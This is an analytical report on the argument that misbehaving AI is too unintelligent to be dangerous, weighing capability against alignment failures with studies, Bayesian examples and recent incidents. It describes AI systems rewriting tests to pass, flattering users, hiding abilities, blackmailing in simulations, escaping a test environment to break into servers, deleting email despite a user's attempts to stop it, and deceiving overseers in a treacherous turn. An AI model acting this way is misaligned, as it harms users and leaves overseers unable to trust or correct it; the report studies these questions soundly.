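# The argument that misbehaving AI is too unintelligent to be dangerous, and its effect on responses to alignment evidence

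## The argument and the ideas needed to judge it

When an AI system lies to a user, cheats on a test or deletes files it was told to keep, people disagree about what to conclude. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with how AI systems might cause serious harm, tend to see it as an early sign of danger. Others find it reassuring because they conclude that the system is stupid, and that nobody needs to fear a stupid machine. In the essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, Ozy Brennan reports hearing a short version of this reasoning: "I'm not worried about AI risk because AIs are really bad at things."

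Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The system misbehaved.
2. An intelligent system would not have misbehaved.
3. So the system is unintelligent.
4. Unintelligent systems are harmless.
5. So there is no need to respond.

People rarely state all five steps. The remark that Brennan quotes presents step 3 as a general fact about AI and then concludes that there is no need to worry, leaving the listener to supply the other steps. The whole pattern can be called *capability denial*.

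In the list, *misbehaviour* means conduct that the developer or user did not want, whatever its cause. It covers both a chatbot that invents a court case and an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) that breaks into a server. *Harmless*, on a fair reading, means that the machine cannot do the large-scale harm that AI safety researchers worry about, such as escaping human control. Few people believe the stronger claim that a stupid machine can never hurt anyone.

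The argument matters because much of the evidence about AI danger consists of misbehaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's primer for policymakers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists advanced models lying, hiding their abilities, sabotaging tasks and, in simulated scenarios, blackmailing people. Musheno treats this behaviour as an urgent warning, but someone who accepts the five steps can take it as evidence that the models are incompetent.

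### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A system's *capability* is what it would succeed in doing if someone directed it to try. Its *propensity* is what it tends to do when it has several options. For example, a driver may have the capability to handle a car at 180 kilometres an hour but a propensity to stay within the speed limit.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the same distinction, and cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the documents that call for evaluating propensities. Companies' safety commitments rely heavily on capability. In a typical commitment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer adds security measures and monitoring if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with biological or nuclear weapons.

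Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turned the distinction into a measurement model. They began with a standard formula from psychometrics, the science of designing tests for people:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply failure gives way to success around that difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) climbs from 0 to 1, so the chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability never hurts. Propensities behave differently, because too much of a tendency can do as much damage as too little. A reckless investor and a paralysed one both lose money. The model for propensities therefore multiplies two curves:

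P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The factor A scales the peak to 1. If u goes to infinity, the second curve flattens to 1, leaving the ordinary ability formula.

One of their illustrations is a system that prefers red objects and must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $200, a mild preference for red doesn't change its choice. But if the blue pot holds only $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice, although the system is able to compare the two sums.

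The researchers then pushed six families of language models in either direction along four tendencies: a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. A preference for red is very different from a tendency to sabotage, so the experiment doesn't show how often dangerous tendencies occur. It does show that capability and propensity can be measured separately, and that a task score can reflect both.

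### Two explanations for a failure

A *capability failure* is misbehaviour that occurs because a system cannot do what people wanted. For example, a spelling checker might mark a correctly spelt surname as a mistake because its dictionary contains no surnames. An *alignment failure* is misbehaviour by a system that could have done what people wanted, but whose training led it to do something else. Jan Leike's *What is the alignment problem?* gives an everyday parallel, though one that involves no training, of a computer that restarts without saving a file even though it is able to save it.

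Leike, who worked on training OpenAI's language models to follow instructions, calls a system capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. When a system doesn't do the task, it therefore lacks capability, alignment, or both. It is often hard to tell which, because showing an alignment failure requires showing that the system could have done what it failed to do. Leike compares this to calling a customer service line and not getting an answer. The person on the phone may not know the answer, or may have been told by their employer to withhold it, and the caller hears the same thing either way.

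Brennan considers many famous AI blunders to be alignment failures. Language models flatter their users even though they are able to disagree, because the people who rated their answers during training tended to prefer agreement. Coding systems sometimes rewrite the tests that a program has to pass, even though they could have looked for the fault instead. Rewriting the tests is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the task that the measure stands for.

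Hallucination, a language model's confident invention of facts, is more contentious. Brennan counts it as an alignment failure because training rewards a lucky guess but not an honest "I don't know". Musheno considers it an ordinary reliability error. The disagreement is partly about whether the model has a usable internal signal of its own uncertainty. If it does and still confidently invents facts, Brennan's description fits. Without such a signal, the model cannot report its uncertainty, and the invention is a capability failure.

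### Misalignment and warning shots

*Misalignment* is the ongoing condition that leads to alignment failures. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define a misaligned system as one that pursues objectives the people in question did not intend. Musheno defines misalignment by behaviour, as any divergence from what developers or users intended, so his definition includes a model that advises someone to walk to a car wash to avoid the traffic. The behavioural definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require working out a system's objectives, but it also covers nearly every software bug, as a commenter on Brennan's essay complained. The definition by objectives is narrower and keeps misalignment distinct from inability.

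Neither definition requires a mind. Brennan uses "goal" as shorthand for what training has shaped a system to do, and takes no position on its inner life. Misalignment doesn't have to mean hostility either. Musheno distinguishes a model that exploits a loophole to finish an assigned task from one with a lasting aim incompatible with human control, and adds that no study has demonstrated such an aim in a publicly released model. Whether a system counts as misaligned also depends on whose intentions are considered. A company's unwanted promotional emails, another of Leike's examples, frustrate the recipient but do what the company intends.

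Writers use the phrase *warning shot* loosely. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces it to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano and compares such an event to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which changed how Americans saw nuclear risk. Some writers apply the phrase to any AI-caused event that raises concern, including an escape attempt stopped before it does damage. Others apply it only to events that cause mass death or something similar. The wiki entry *Warning shot* on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe and calls lesser events "warning signs".

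A definition between these extremes suits this report best. A warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger, and that prompts them to act. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, whether or not anyone notices it. It becomes a warning shot only if people conclude that there is a larger danger and act on that conclusion, and a person who has reached step 5 will do neither.

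In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called for people to treat the event as a warning shot, according to *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Many other people declined to, and most of the reasons they gave were not capability denial.

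### Four neighbouring arguments

Some said that the company had staged or exaggerated the event as marketing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave the Associated Press a milder version. He did not allege staging, but said the disclosure served OpenAI's need to raise money because investors take stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. The marketing argument disputes step 1, or at least the size of what happened, and often leads to step 5. It has nothing in common with step 2, because misbehaviour can only work as an advertisement if the audience takes it as a sign of ability.

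Others object that machines have no intentions, so "lied" and "went rogue" are the wrong words. They accept step 1 once it is reworded, and some sound as though they accept step 3. But their objection rests on what kind of thing a machine is, so it would apply equally to a machine that never made a mistake. They disagree about step 5. In some of the replies that Casey Newton collected in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, people used the point to dismiss the event, whereas Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism in an article that also reports researchers' calls for a slowdown.

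Another argument is that careless operators are to blame. It shares only step 1, since its conclusion is that somebody should respond by holding the company to account. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Higgins (2026) combines it with the point about intentions, arguing that AI cannot act independently, that OpenAI could have forbidden its agents to hack, and that talk of rogue machines excuses the company. Higgins wants regulation. A month later, in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), Higgins added part of the marketing argument, blaming the panic on commentators who had uncritically accepted the industry's account of how powerful its agents were.

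The last of the four is that the test produced the behaviour. People who say this accept step 1 within the test but doubt that it would hold elsewhere. They don't rely on steps 2 to 4. Some critics of the Hugging Face disclosure made this point by noting that OpenAI's own staff had switched off some of the safeguards.

Uuk and colleagues make a much more careful case. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and reward hacking. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. No study did well on the third criterion. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which grades the quality and direction of the evidence and does not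 estimate probability. They say explicitly that this grade is no reason for inaction, so they stop well short of step 5. Their review covers models up to mid-2025, a year before the break-in.

People can also stay calm about an incident while taking the system's abilities at face value. Thickstun remarked that language models can use the same capabilities to attack computer networks and to help defend them. That view is close to the opposite of step 3.

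### Capability denial and "AI denialism"

"Capability denial" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. Some people who write about AI risk use it for any disbelief in what AI can do. The narrower sense covers only the argument that an AI's misbehaviour shows it is stupid and therefore safe. It excludes doubts about AI's abilities that are based on disappointing productivity figures.

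"AI denialism" is a broader, polemical term. Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, applies it to the opinions that AI is incompetent, that it merely recombines patterns in its training data, and that its economic effects will be small. Newton applies it to the marketing argument and the argument about intentions. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, uses a similar label for people who deny the risk. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), Richard Stevens objects that the word poisons the well by marking critics as unsound before anyone has answered them. He was replying to an essay by the technologist Louis Rosenberg, which explained doubts about AI as the first stage of grief.

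The complaint is partly right, and the word "denial" has a little of the same connotation even in the narrower phrase "capability denial". Calling an argument capability denial identifies its steps but does not refute it.

Mounk's first category comes closest to the five steps, but the fit is loose. His leading example is the *New Yorker* writer Jia Tolentino, who complains that AI hallucinates, launders bias and leaves its users lonelier. In the passage Mounk quotes, she presents hallucinations as another reason to dislike AI, not as a reason to think it safe.

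## Does the argument hold up as logic?

The five-step argument is logically valid, so anyone who agrees that the system misbehaved but rejects the conclusion has to reject either step 2 (an intelligent system would not have misbehaved) or step 4 (unintelligent systems are harmless). One of these claims can be true even if the other is false.

### Would an intelligent system have behaved better?

In *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, Brennan imagines a military drone that shoots a child. The drone might be unable to aim or to make sense of its camera images. Or it might have learned to shoot people in hats, because every soldier in its training data wore one and no civilian did, and the child was wearing a hat. A newspaper might call the drone stupid in either case. But better aim would help with the first problem, while making the drone that shoots people in hats more deadly.

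Step 2 doesn't account for the second drone, because it assumes that a system able to do what people want will also tend to do it. A defender might point out that a really intelligent drone would work out that nobody wanted it to shoot children, and it probably would, but it could still shoot them. Telemarketers, for example, ring people even though they know most of them don't want the call.

A more ambitious reply is that intelligence brings good values with it. The legal scholar Danaher is somewhat sympathetic to this view in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. He suggests that if there are moral truths anyone can verify, more intelligent beings are more likely to discover them and act on them. Even if that is correct, it applies mainly to very intelligent systems and to moral questions, but much AI misbehaviour, such as rewriting a program's tests, is doing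 a different task from the one the user had in mind.

In practice it is hard to tell which kind of drone one is looking at. The customer service caller in Leike's *What is the alignment problem?* has the same trouble knowing why no answer comes, but can learn something by asking about other things. If the representative answers questions about upgrades quickly and exactly but becomes vague whenever refunds come up, ignorance looks less likely.

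The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, turn this sort of probing into a definition of capability. A model can do a task if there is some set of conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. Harding and Sharadin don't claim that models have a will.

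They also give a test for whether a model is trying to do a task. Suppose someone asks a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it was adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but writing "plus" instead of "+" should not. Now suppose the user had told it to answer 57 to every question. It would still get 23 + 34 right, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34, which would show that it wasn't adding. An evaluator should throw out the answers the model gave without trying to do the task and judge its ability by the rest.

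Capability denial skips this sorting. It resembles a procedure that Harding and Sharadin describe and reject, in which an evaluator asks one question and concludes from a wrong answer that the ability is missing. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries but sometimes gets it wrong because he is distracted or the light is poor. Their more telling example is training on human feedback, which makes chatbots much less likely to produce hate speech. They argue that this training mostly reduces how often a model tries to produce it and leaves the ability intact, because unusual prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

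The same account is also a problem for people who are quick to take alarm, because an accidental success doesn't show ability any more than a failure without trying shows inability. Someone who reads a cunning plan in a model's output should ask whether the plan would have changed in different circumstances, or whether the model was repeating something from its training data. Harding and Sharadin also admit that their test cannot distinguish between two tasks that produce the same outputs in all conditions, and sometimes researchers will have to look inside the model.

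### Is every bug an alignment failure?

One reader of Brennan's essay complained that "misalignment" covers nearly every software bug. The reader thought the concept had been worth studying because it identified a new kind of risk, a machine that behaves as though actively hostile, and that most of Brennan's examples did not show such behavior.

Some researchers use "misalignment" very loosely. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions of real programming work, applies the term to visible breakdowns that a developer has to correct, including cases where the agent did not carry out an instruction correctly. That definition doesn't distinguish inability from other causes. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) is stricter. It doesn't count a wrong answer as misalignment if the model attempted the task in good faith, because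 the model isn't gaming anything.

An older paper has a more useful test. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which presented OpenAI's programming model Codex, calls a model misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, and two further things are true:

- the model is able to produce A instead
- the model is able to tell the situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B.

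The ability can be latent, but it must already exist, so that better prompts or a little extra training can bring it out without adding anything new. This excludes most ordinary bugs. For example, a payroll program with the wrong tax rate cannot produce the right figure until somebody rewrites it. Brennan's second drone counts as misaligned only if a little training would get it to distinguish soldiers from children in hats. If its camera is too poor to show the difference, the drone has a capability problem.

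The researchers tried the test on Codex. They took 30 programming problems and wrote a solution to each with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. Then they gave Codex new problems, each preceded by three worked examples that were either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, so it was capable of better code than it wrote. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. The gap between its performance after correct examples and after buggy ones grew with the size of the model.

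Codex probably did this because it had learned to continue text in the style in which it began, and sloppy code is usually followed by more sloppy code. The researchers considered whether the buggy examples had confused the model, which would be a capability failure. They thought this played little part, because the public code that Codex learned from is full of such bugs. They assumed but did not show that a little training would teach the model to recognise the instruction, so their case is good but not conclusive.

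Step 2 is a claim about where failures come from. Some off-by-one errors seem to have come from models that could have avoided them, even though the errors look stupid. The reader is right that failures like this are a long way from a machine that turns on its owners, and nobody would call Codex hostile.

### What a blunder is evidence of

A defender can give up the general rule and say that misbehaviour is usually a sign of weakness. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows what would follow from this claim about probabilities. The example below uses invented numbers.

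Suppose half of all AI systems are weak and half are strong, and one in five of each group is misaligned. The table gives each type's share of all systems, its chance of committing a crude blunder, and its chance of misbehaving in a way that takes skill. It also gives the probability that a system is of each type after an observer has seen it do one or the other.

| Type of system | Share at the start | Chance of a crude blunder | Probability after a blunder | Chance of a skilled act | Probability after a skilled act |
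| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, aligned | 40% | 30% | 54.5% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| Weak, misaligned | 10% | 50% | 22.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Strong, aligned | 40% | 5% | 9.1% | 1% | 27.6% |
| Strong, misaligned | 10% | 30% | 13.6% | 10% | 69.0% |

The fourth column shows each type's new probability, which is its starting share times its chance of a blunder, divided by the sum of these products for all the types. The products are 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, which add up to 0.22. For example, 0.03 / 0.22 is 13.6%.

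The defender is right that a crude blunder raises the chance that the system is weak, from 50% to 77%. But it also raises the chance that the system is strong and misaligned, from 10% to 14%. Both can rise because the chance that it is strong and aligned falls from 40% to 9%. In general, an event makes a type of system more likely if that type produces the event more often than the average system does, which here is 22% of the time.

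The second rise depends on the numbers chosen. If strong misaligned systems blundered only 10% of the time, their probability would fall to 5% after a blunder, which would then be reassuring on both counts. The break-even rate is about 21%. The defender therefore needs strong misaligned systems to blunder only rarely, and whether they do is a question for experiments. Some experiments, such as those in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), have found larger models failing more incoherently than smaller ones. Step 2 in its original form assumes the answer, since it sets the chance of a blunder to zero for every strong system.

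The example also assumes that strength and alignment are independent. *No More, No Less* (2026) offers some support for this. It tested software agents on tasks with extra instructions planted along the way, and found that capability and alignment with the user's task were only weakly related. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest on capability but comparatively low on alignment, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had an alignment score much closer to its capability score. But this is a narrow kind of alignment, and the result may not apply to more serious kinds.

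After an act that takes skill, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, the chance that the system is weak falls to 3%, and the chance that it is strong and misaligned rises to 69%. Many real incidents contain both skilled and clumsy conduct. If an observer sees a skilled act and a blunder from the same system, and the two events are independent for each type of system, the chance of "strong and misaligned" rises further, to 89%. This is because the skilled act has nearly ruled out weak systems, so the blunder mainly lowers the chance that the system is strong and aligned.

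People often know how strong a system is from other sources, because developers and outside testers measure it. An observer who is already certain that a system is strong learns nothing about its ability from a stupid-looking mistake, but can learn a good deal about its alignment. For example, the mistake might raise their estimate of the chance that the system is misaligned from 20% to 60%.

So it can be reasonable to infer stupidity from misbehaviour when a system makes crude mistakes and nobody has measured its abilities. Even then, the inference does not rule out that the system is dangerous. The right judgement about a particular incident depends on how much skill the conduct required and what else people know about the system.

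### Are unintelligent systems harmless?

Step 4 starts from the true premise that a system cannot do what it lacks the ability to do. Brennan agrees that the drone with poor aim is much safer than the one that shoots people in hats. The Codex paper gives a real example. When tested on hacking, the model struggled to write some standard kinds of attack and performed poorly compared with even rudimentary scanning tools at finding security flaws. The paper concluded that Codex models gave attackers no particular advantage over conventional tools. It was therefore correct to say in 2021 that such a model was too weak to be a serious hacking threat.

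That reassurance applied only to Codex as it was at the time. Five years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Step 4 can therefore be true of a system today and still be a poor guide to its successors. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper that compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, points out that scheming takes both propensity and capability. One system may try to avoid a shutdown but lack the means, while another may manage it when told to but otherwise show no inclination. The reassurance in step 4 rests on the first system's lack of capability. But AI companies spend most of their effort on adding capability, and the propensity may still be there when they succeed.

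Harm also depends on *access*, meaning what people have connected the system to and allowed it to do. A brilliant system with no outside connections may do less damage than a mediocre one with the company's passwords. Two examples in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) show access going wrong without much intelligence on the system's part. In the first, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an agent to her real email account. It began deleting messages and kept going despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand. In the second, another agent inside Meta posted an answer without approval. An employee acted on the bad advice, and for a while staff could see sensitive data they had no permission to see.

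The essay then argues that most stories about AI takeover make the AI extremely clever because they assume the people resisting it are fairly competent. It describes a government ordering a company to switch off its safety filters, a company leaving out a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs, and people openly helping a dangerous system because they find it exciting or profitable. If people behave like this, a moderately capable AI might be able to take over.

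This is a good reason to doubt that only a genius machine could be dangerous, but weaker support for the claim that a stupid one could cause a catastrophe, because the AIs in these scenarios are slightly better than humans in the relevant fields and can do original science. One commenter pointed out that AI development depends on many things working. If mediocre AIs filled the internet with scams and broken code and disrupted the chip factories, AI progress might stop while most people were still alive. If "harmless" means "unable to cause human extinction", nobody has given a convincing account of how a really weak system could be harmful, though such a system could still cause lesser disasters.

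People also tend to give more reliable systems more access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview reports that staff found the model unusually reliable and well aligned, and so used it more broadly and often with less human involvement. It rarely failed, but when it did, some of its actions were quite concerning. The company considered it both the best-aligned model it had released and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison with mountaineering, where a careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because few people would follow the novice up a difficult mountain.

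Suppose a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one, and people respond by giving it work in which each failure does fifty times as much damage. Expected harm is the chance of failure multiplied by the damage, so it goes up fivefold.

### "The smarter the AI, the safer it is"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines how people might learn the wrong lesson from AI mishaps in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgment by the AIs, and many people call for smarter systems with more common sense. Engineers build them, and there are fewer accidents. The public concludes that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is."

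In the story, good data support this conclusion. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage, and its behaviour improves as its intelligence rises. When they let it out, it turns on them. Bostrom summarises the pattern as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

Most early accidents happen because the system isn't capable enough. A self-driving truck that detects other cars more reliably hits fewer of them, so the accident rate falls as ability rises. But that decline reflects only the failures that more ability can fix. Once these are mostly gone, a larger share of the remaining failures come from systems doing something other than what people wanted, and more ability makes those failures worse.

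Bostrom calls the reversal a *treacherous turn*. In one version, the AI deliberately behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to. In another, it doesn't plan to deceive anyone. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first it can only do that by being useful and pleasant, which it gets better at every year. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might malfunction in a reassuring way so that engineers who study the failure trust the next system more.

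The people in the story accept something close to step 2. They think the mishaps came from a lack of intelligence, so they ask for more of it. Someone who dismisses an AI blunder as stupidity can therefore share a premise with someone who wants to build smarter systems as fast as possible.

The story doesn't show that the trend will reverse, though. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue against a sudden turn. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticizes the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They see a long continuum between agents with no power and agents that could take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since it would be hard to shut down but cannot conquer anyone. They argue that AI systems will pass through that middle range too, and that developers will be able to find and fix problems there, as engineers did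 with cars and planes. They point out that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and attribute this to ordinary patching.

This is probably the best reason to expect that Bostrom's story will not come true, but it does not support capability denial. Patching works only if people study the failures of moderately capable systems and ask what the same fault would do in a stronger one. Someone who concludes that a failure shows stupidity and needs no response has abandoned the process that Barnett and colleagues rely on.

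### Would a deceitful system be a useless one?

Some sceptics accept that AI systems deceive people but still don't expect a catastrophe. They think the deceit that training encourages is mostly like a lazy employee's. Faking a result is usually easier than achieving it, so a system whose trainers can't tell the difference will learn to fake. Such a system will fail its owners, and it will also fail a terrorist by confidently describing a weapon that doesn't work. On this view, developers will either fix the cheating or be left with AI too unreliable to be very dangerous.

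This is a serious argument. Unlike capability denial, it accepts that the system is misaligned and explains why that might limit what it can do. It also fits much everyday experience with chatbots. Its weak point is the assumption that developers can only eliminate all of the cheating or none of it. They can eliminate it where they can check the results, for example by running a program to see whether it works. The system then becomes capable in those areas and may go on cheating in others. Hacking is an area where results are fairly easy to check, because it is clear whether the attacker got into the server.

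Poor work is also a warning only if someone notices it. Leike's essay describes the hard part of alignment as training systems on tasks that people find difficult to evaluate. As the tasks get harder, people get worse at judging whether the result is what they wanted. A system could deceive them on such tasks for a long time while its work appeared excellent.

Misbehaviour does not always make a system less useful to the person using it. In *No More, No Less*, the main problem was that agents did too much. In a substantial fraction of trials, they followed both the planted instructions that mattered for the task and those that were distractions. The agents were often still doing the user's task, so a user who looked only at the finished job might have been satisfied.

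### When good behaviour looks suspicious

Some people on the other side make a mistake that mirrors capability denial. They say an AI is dangerous if it misbehaves, but if it behaves well, they say that is exactly what a dangerous AI would do. Danaher compares Bostrom's treacherous turn to a position in the philosophy of religion. Many philosophers argue that some suffering appears to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, which makes the existence of a good and all-powerful God unlikely. "Sceptical theists" answer that humans understand too little to conclude that suffering is pointless because it appears to be. According to Danaher, Bostrom makes a similar objection when testers infer that an AI is benevolent because it appears to be, replying that the AI may be following a longer-term plan than they can understand.

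Bostrom allows that an AI might fail tests on purpose to hide its abilities. Danaher writes that, if so, a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson could already be a superintelligence biding its time. He offers two conclusions and does not choose between them. The first is that the treacherous turn leads to absurdities, much like David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and that its believers should abandon or revise it. The second is that the idea is right, and that people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and shut down all AI research.

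Danaher's complaint is about absurdity, and Barnett and colleagues make the related complaint that such views cannot be tested. For example, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues say that a theory of dangerous AI is worth believing only if it makes falsifiable predictions about earlier, weaker systems.

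Bayes' rule supports part of this complaint. In the illustrative example, a blunder raises the chance that a system is misaligned from 20% to 36%. It follows that the absence of a blunder has to lower it, in this case to 15%, because the two results, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the original 20%. Someone who treats bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment must therefore treat good behaviour as at least slight evidence against it. Good behaviour could be a bad sign only if misaligned systems behaved better than aligned ones. (People do sometimes distrust a salesman for being too nice, but they need a reason.)

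However, passing a test gives very little reassurance if a misaligned system would pass almost as often as an aligned one. The newsletter review *Claude Mythos* takes roughly this position, saying that a model like Mythos was more or less bound to appear aligned because it had both the incentive and the ability to do so. That is a fair reason to discount the model's good behaviour, but it would be a mistake to count it as evidence of a hidden plan.

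To escape the charge, people who suspect concealment need observations that would differ between an honest system and a concealing one. Testers could compare how a system behaves with and without signs that it is being watched. To check for a hidden ability, they could give the system a little extra training and see whether its scores jump, since Harding and Sharadin point out that an ability that appears after very little training was probably there already. They could also examine its internal workings. The Codex paper called for tools to do this in 2021, arguing that behaviour alone might never settle whether a model is aligned. None of these methods is foolproof, and Bostrom thinks that a sufficiently clever AI could disguise even its internal workings.

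But an AI would have to become that clever first. Bostrom allows for a brief period, which he calls the conception of deception, between an AI's first thought of hiding something and its success in hiding it. If systems acquire the ability to deceive gradually, many of them should go through a stage of telling lies that are easy to catch and attempting cover-ups that fail. This is the kind of prediction about weak systems that Barnett and colleagues ask for. If researchers with good methods found no such attempts in one generation of models after another, that would count heavily against the theory. Finding them would support it, although Barnett and colleagues would say that lying is common among humans and no sign of alien motives. Either way, clumsy deceit is some of the best evidence available on the question, and capability denial means dismissing it because it is clumsy.

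## What experiments on AI systems show about misbehaviour and ability

If step 2 is right and intelligent systems don't misbehave, misbehaviour should become rarer as AI systems become more able. Researchers have tested this in several ways and found that more able models make fewer ordinary mistakes, but have often cheated more than earlier models, at least until the newest generation.

### Is AI a "hot mess"?

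Hägele and colleagues, whose study came out of a research programme at Anthropic, were less interested in how often models fail than in what the failures look like. A system might make the same mistake every time, as if it were pursuing the wrong goal. Or it might be a "hot mess" that fails differently on each try. To tell these apart, the researchers used a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

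Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from scatter is then:

Incoherence = Variance / Error

This *error incoherence* runs from 0, for a system that repeats one mistake, to 1, for a system whose errors are all scatter.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One system always answers 13. Its bias is 3 and its variance is 0, so its mean squared error is 3² + 0 = 9. Another system answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average answer is 10, so its bias is 0, but each answer is 3 away from the average, so its variance is 9 and its mean squared error is also 9. Incoherence is the variance divided by the mean squared error, which is 0/9 = 0 for the first system and 9/9 = 1 for the second.

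Suppose the correct number is 10, and one system always answers 13 while a second gives answers scattered around 10. Neither is useful to someone who can ask only once. Asking many times and averaging the answers gets close to 10 with the second system but doesn't help with the first. Similarly, when the researchers pooled answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. This is another reason not to infer from one wrong answer that a system lacks an ability.

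The main experiments used o4-mini, the related model o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Qwen3, a family of Chinese models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered safety questions, including some about being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. They adapted the formula to each task. For the bug fixes, for example, they recorded which of the program's tests each attempt passed.

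The study's most robust finding was that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. This held for every task and every leading model tested. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models answered more questions correctly, and their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy.

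The researchers also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the right point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude in their summary for a wider audience that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

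### What the critics said

The paper annoyed a number of people who work on AI safety. One complaint was that it measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which ignores how large the error is. For example, a small model might have a squared bias of 90 and a variance of 10, and a larger one a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9. The larger model's error is a tenth of the small model's, and its answers scatter slightly less, yet its incoherence is 0.9 and the small model's is 0.1. One of the researchers behind the paper conceded that a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

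Critics also pointed out that models reason for longer on harder questions, where everyone makes more random mistakes. The researchers had anticipated this problem and split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate. This answers most of the objection, but perhaps not all of it. A critic replied that on some questions a short argument can plausibly lead to only one answer, while long arguments can lead to several. The scatter in the answers would then come from the question and would be weak evidence about the model.

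The third complaint was that the paper assumed that systems would not be deceptive. The researchers answered that their framework covers deceptive systems, whose errors would appear as bias because they would repeatedly bring about the same unwanted outcome. The critics seem to have the stronger argument, because a system would produce no unusual errors to measure before the kind of treacherous turn Bostrom describes.

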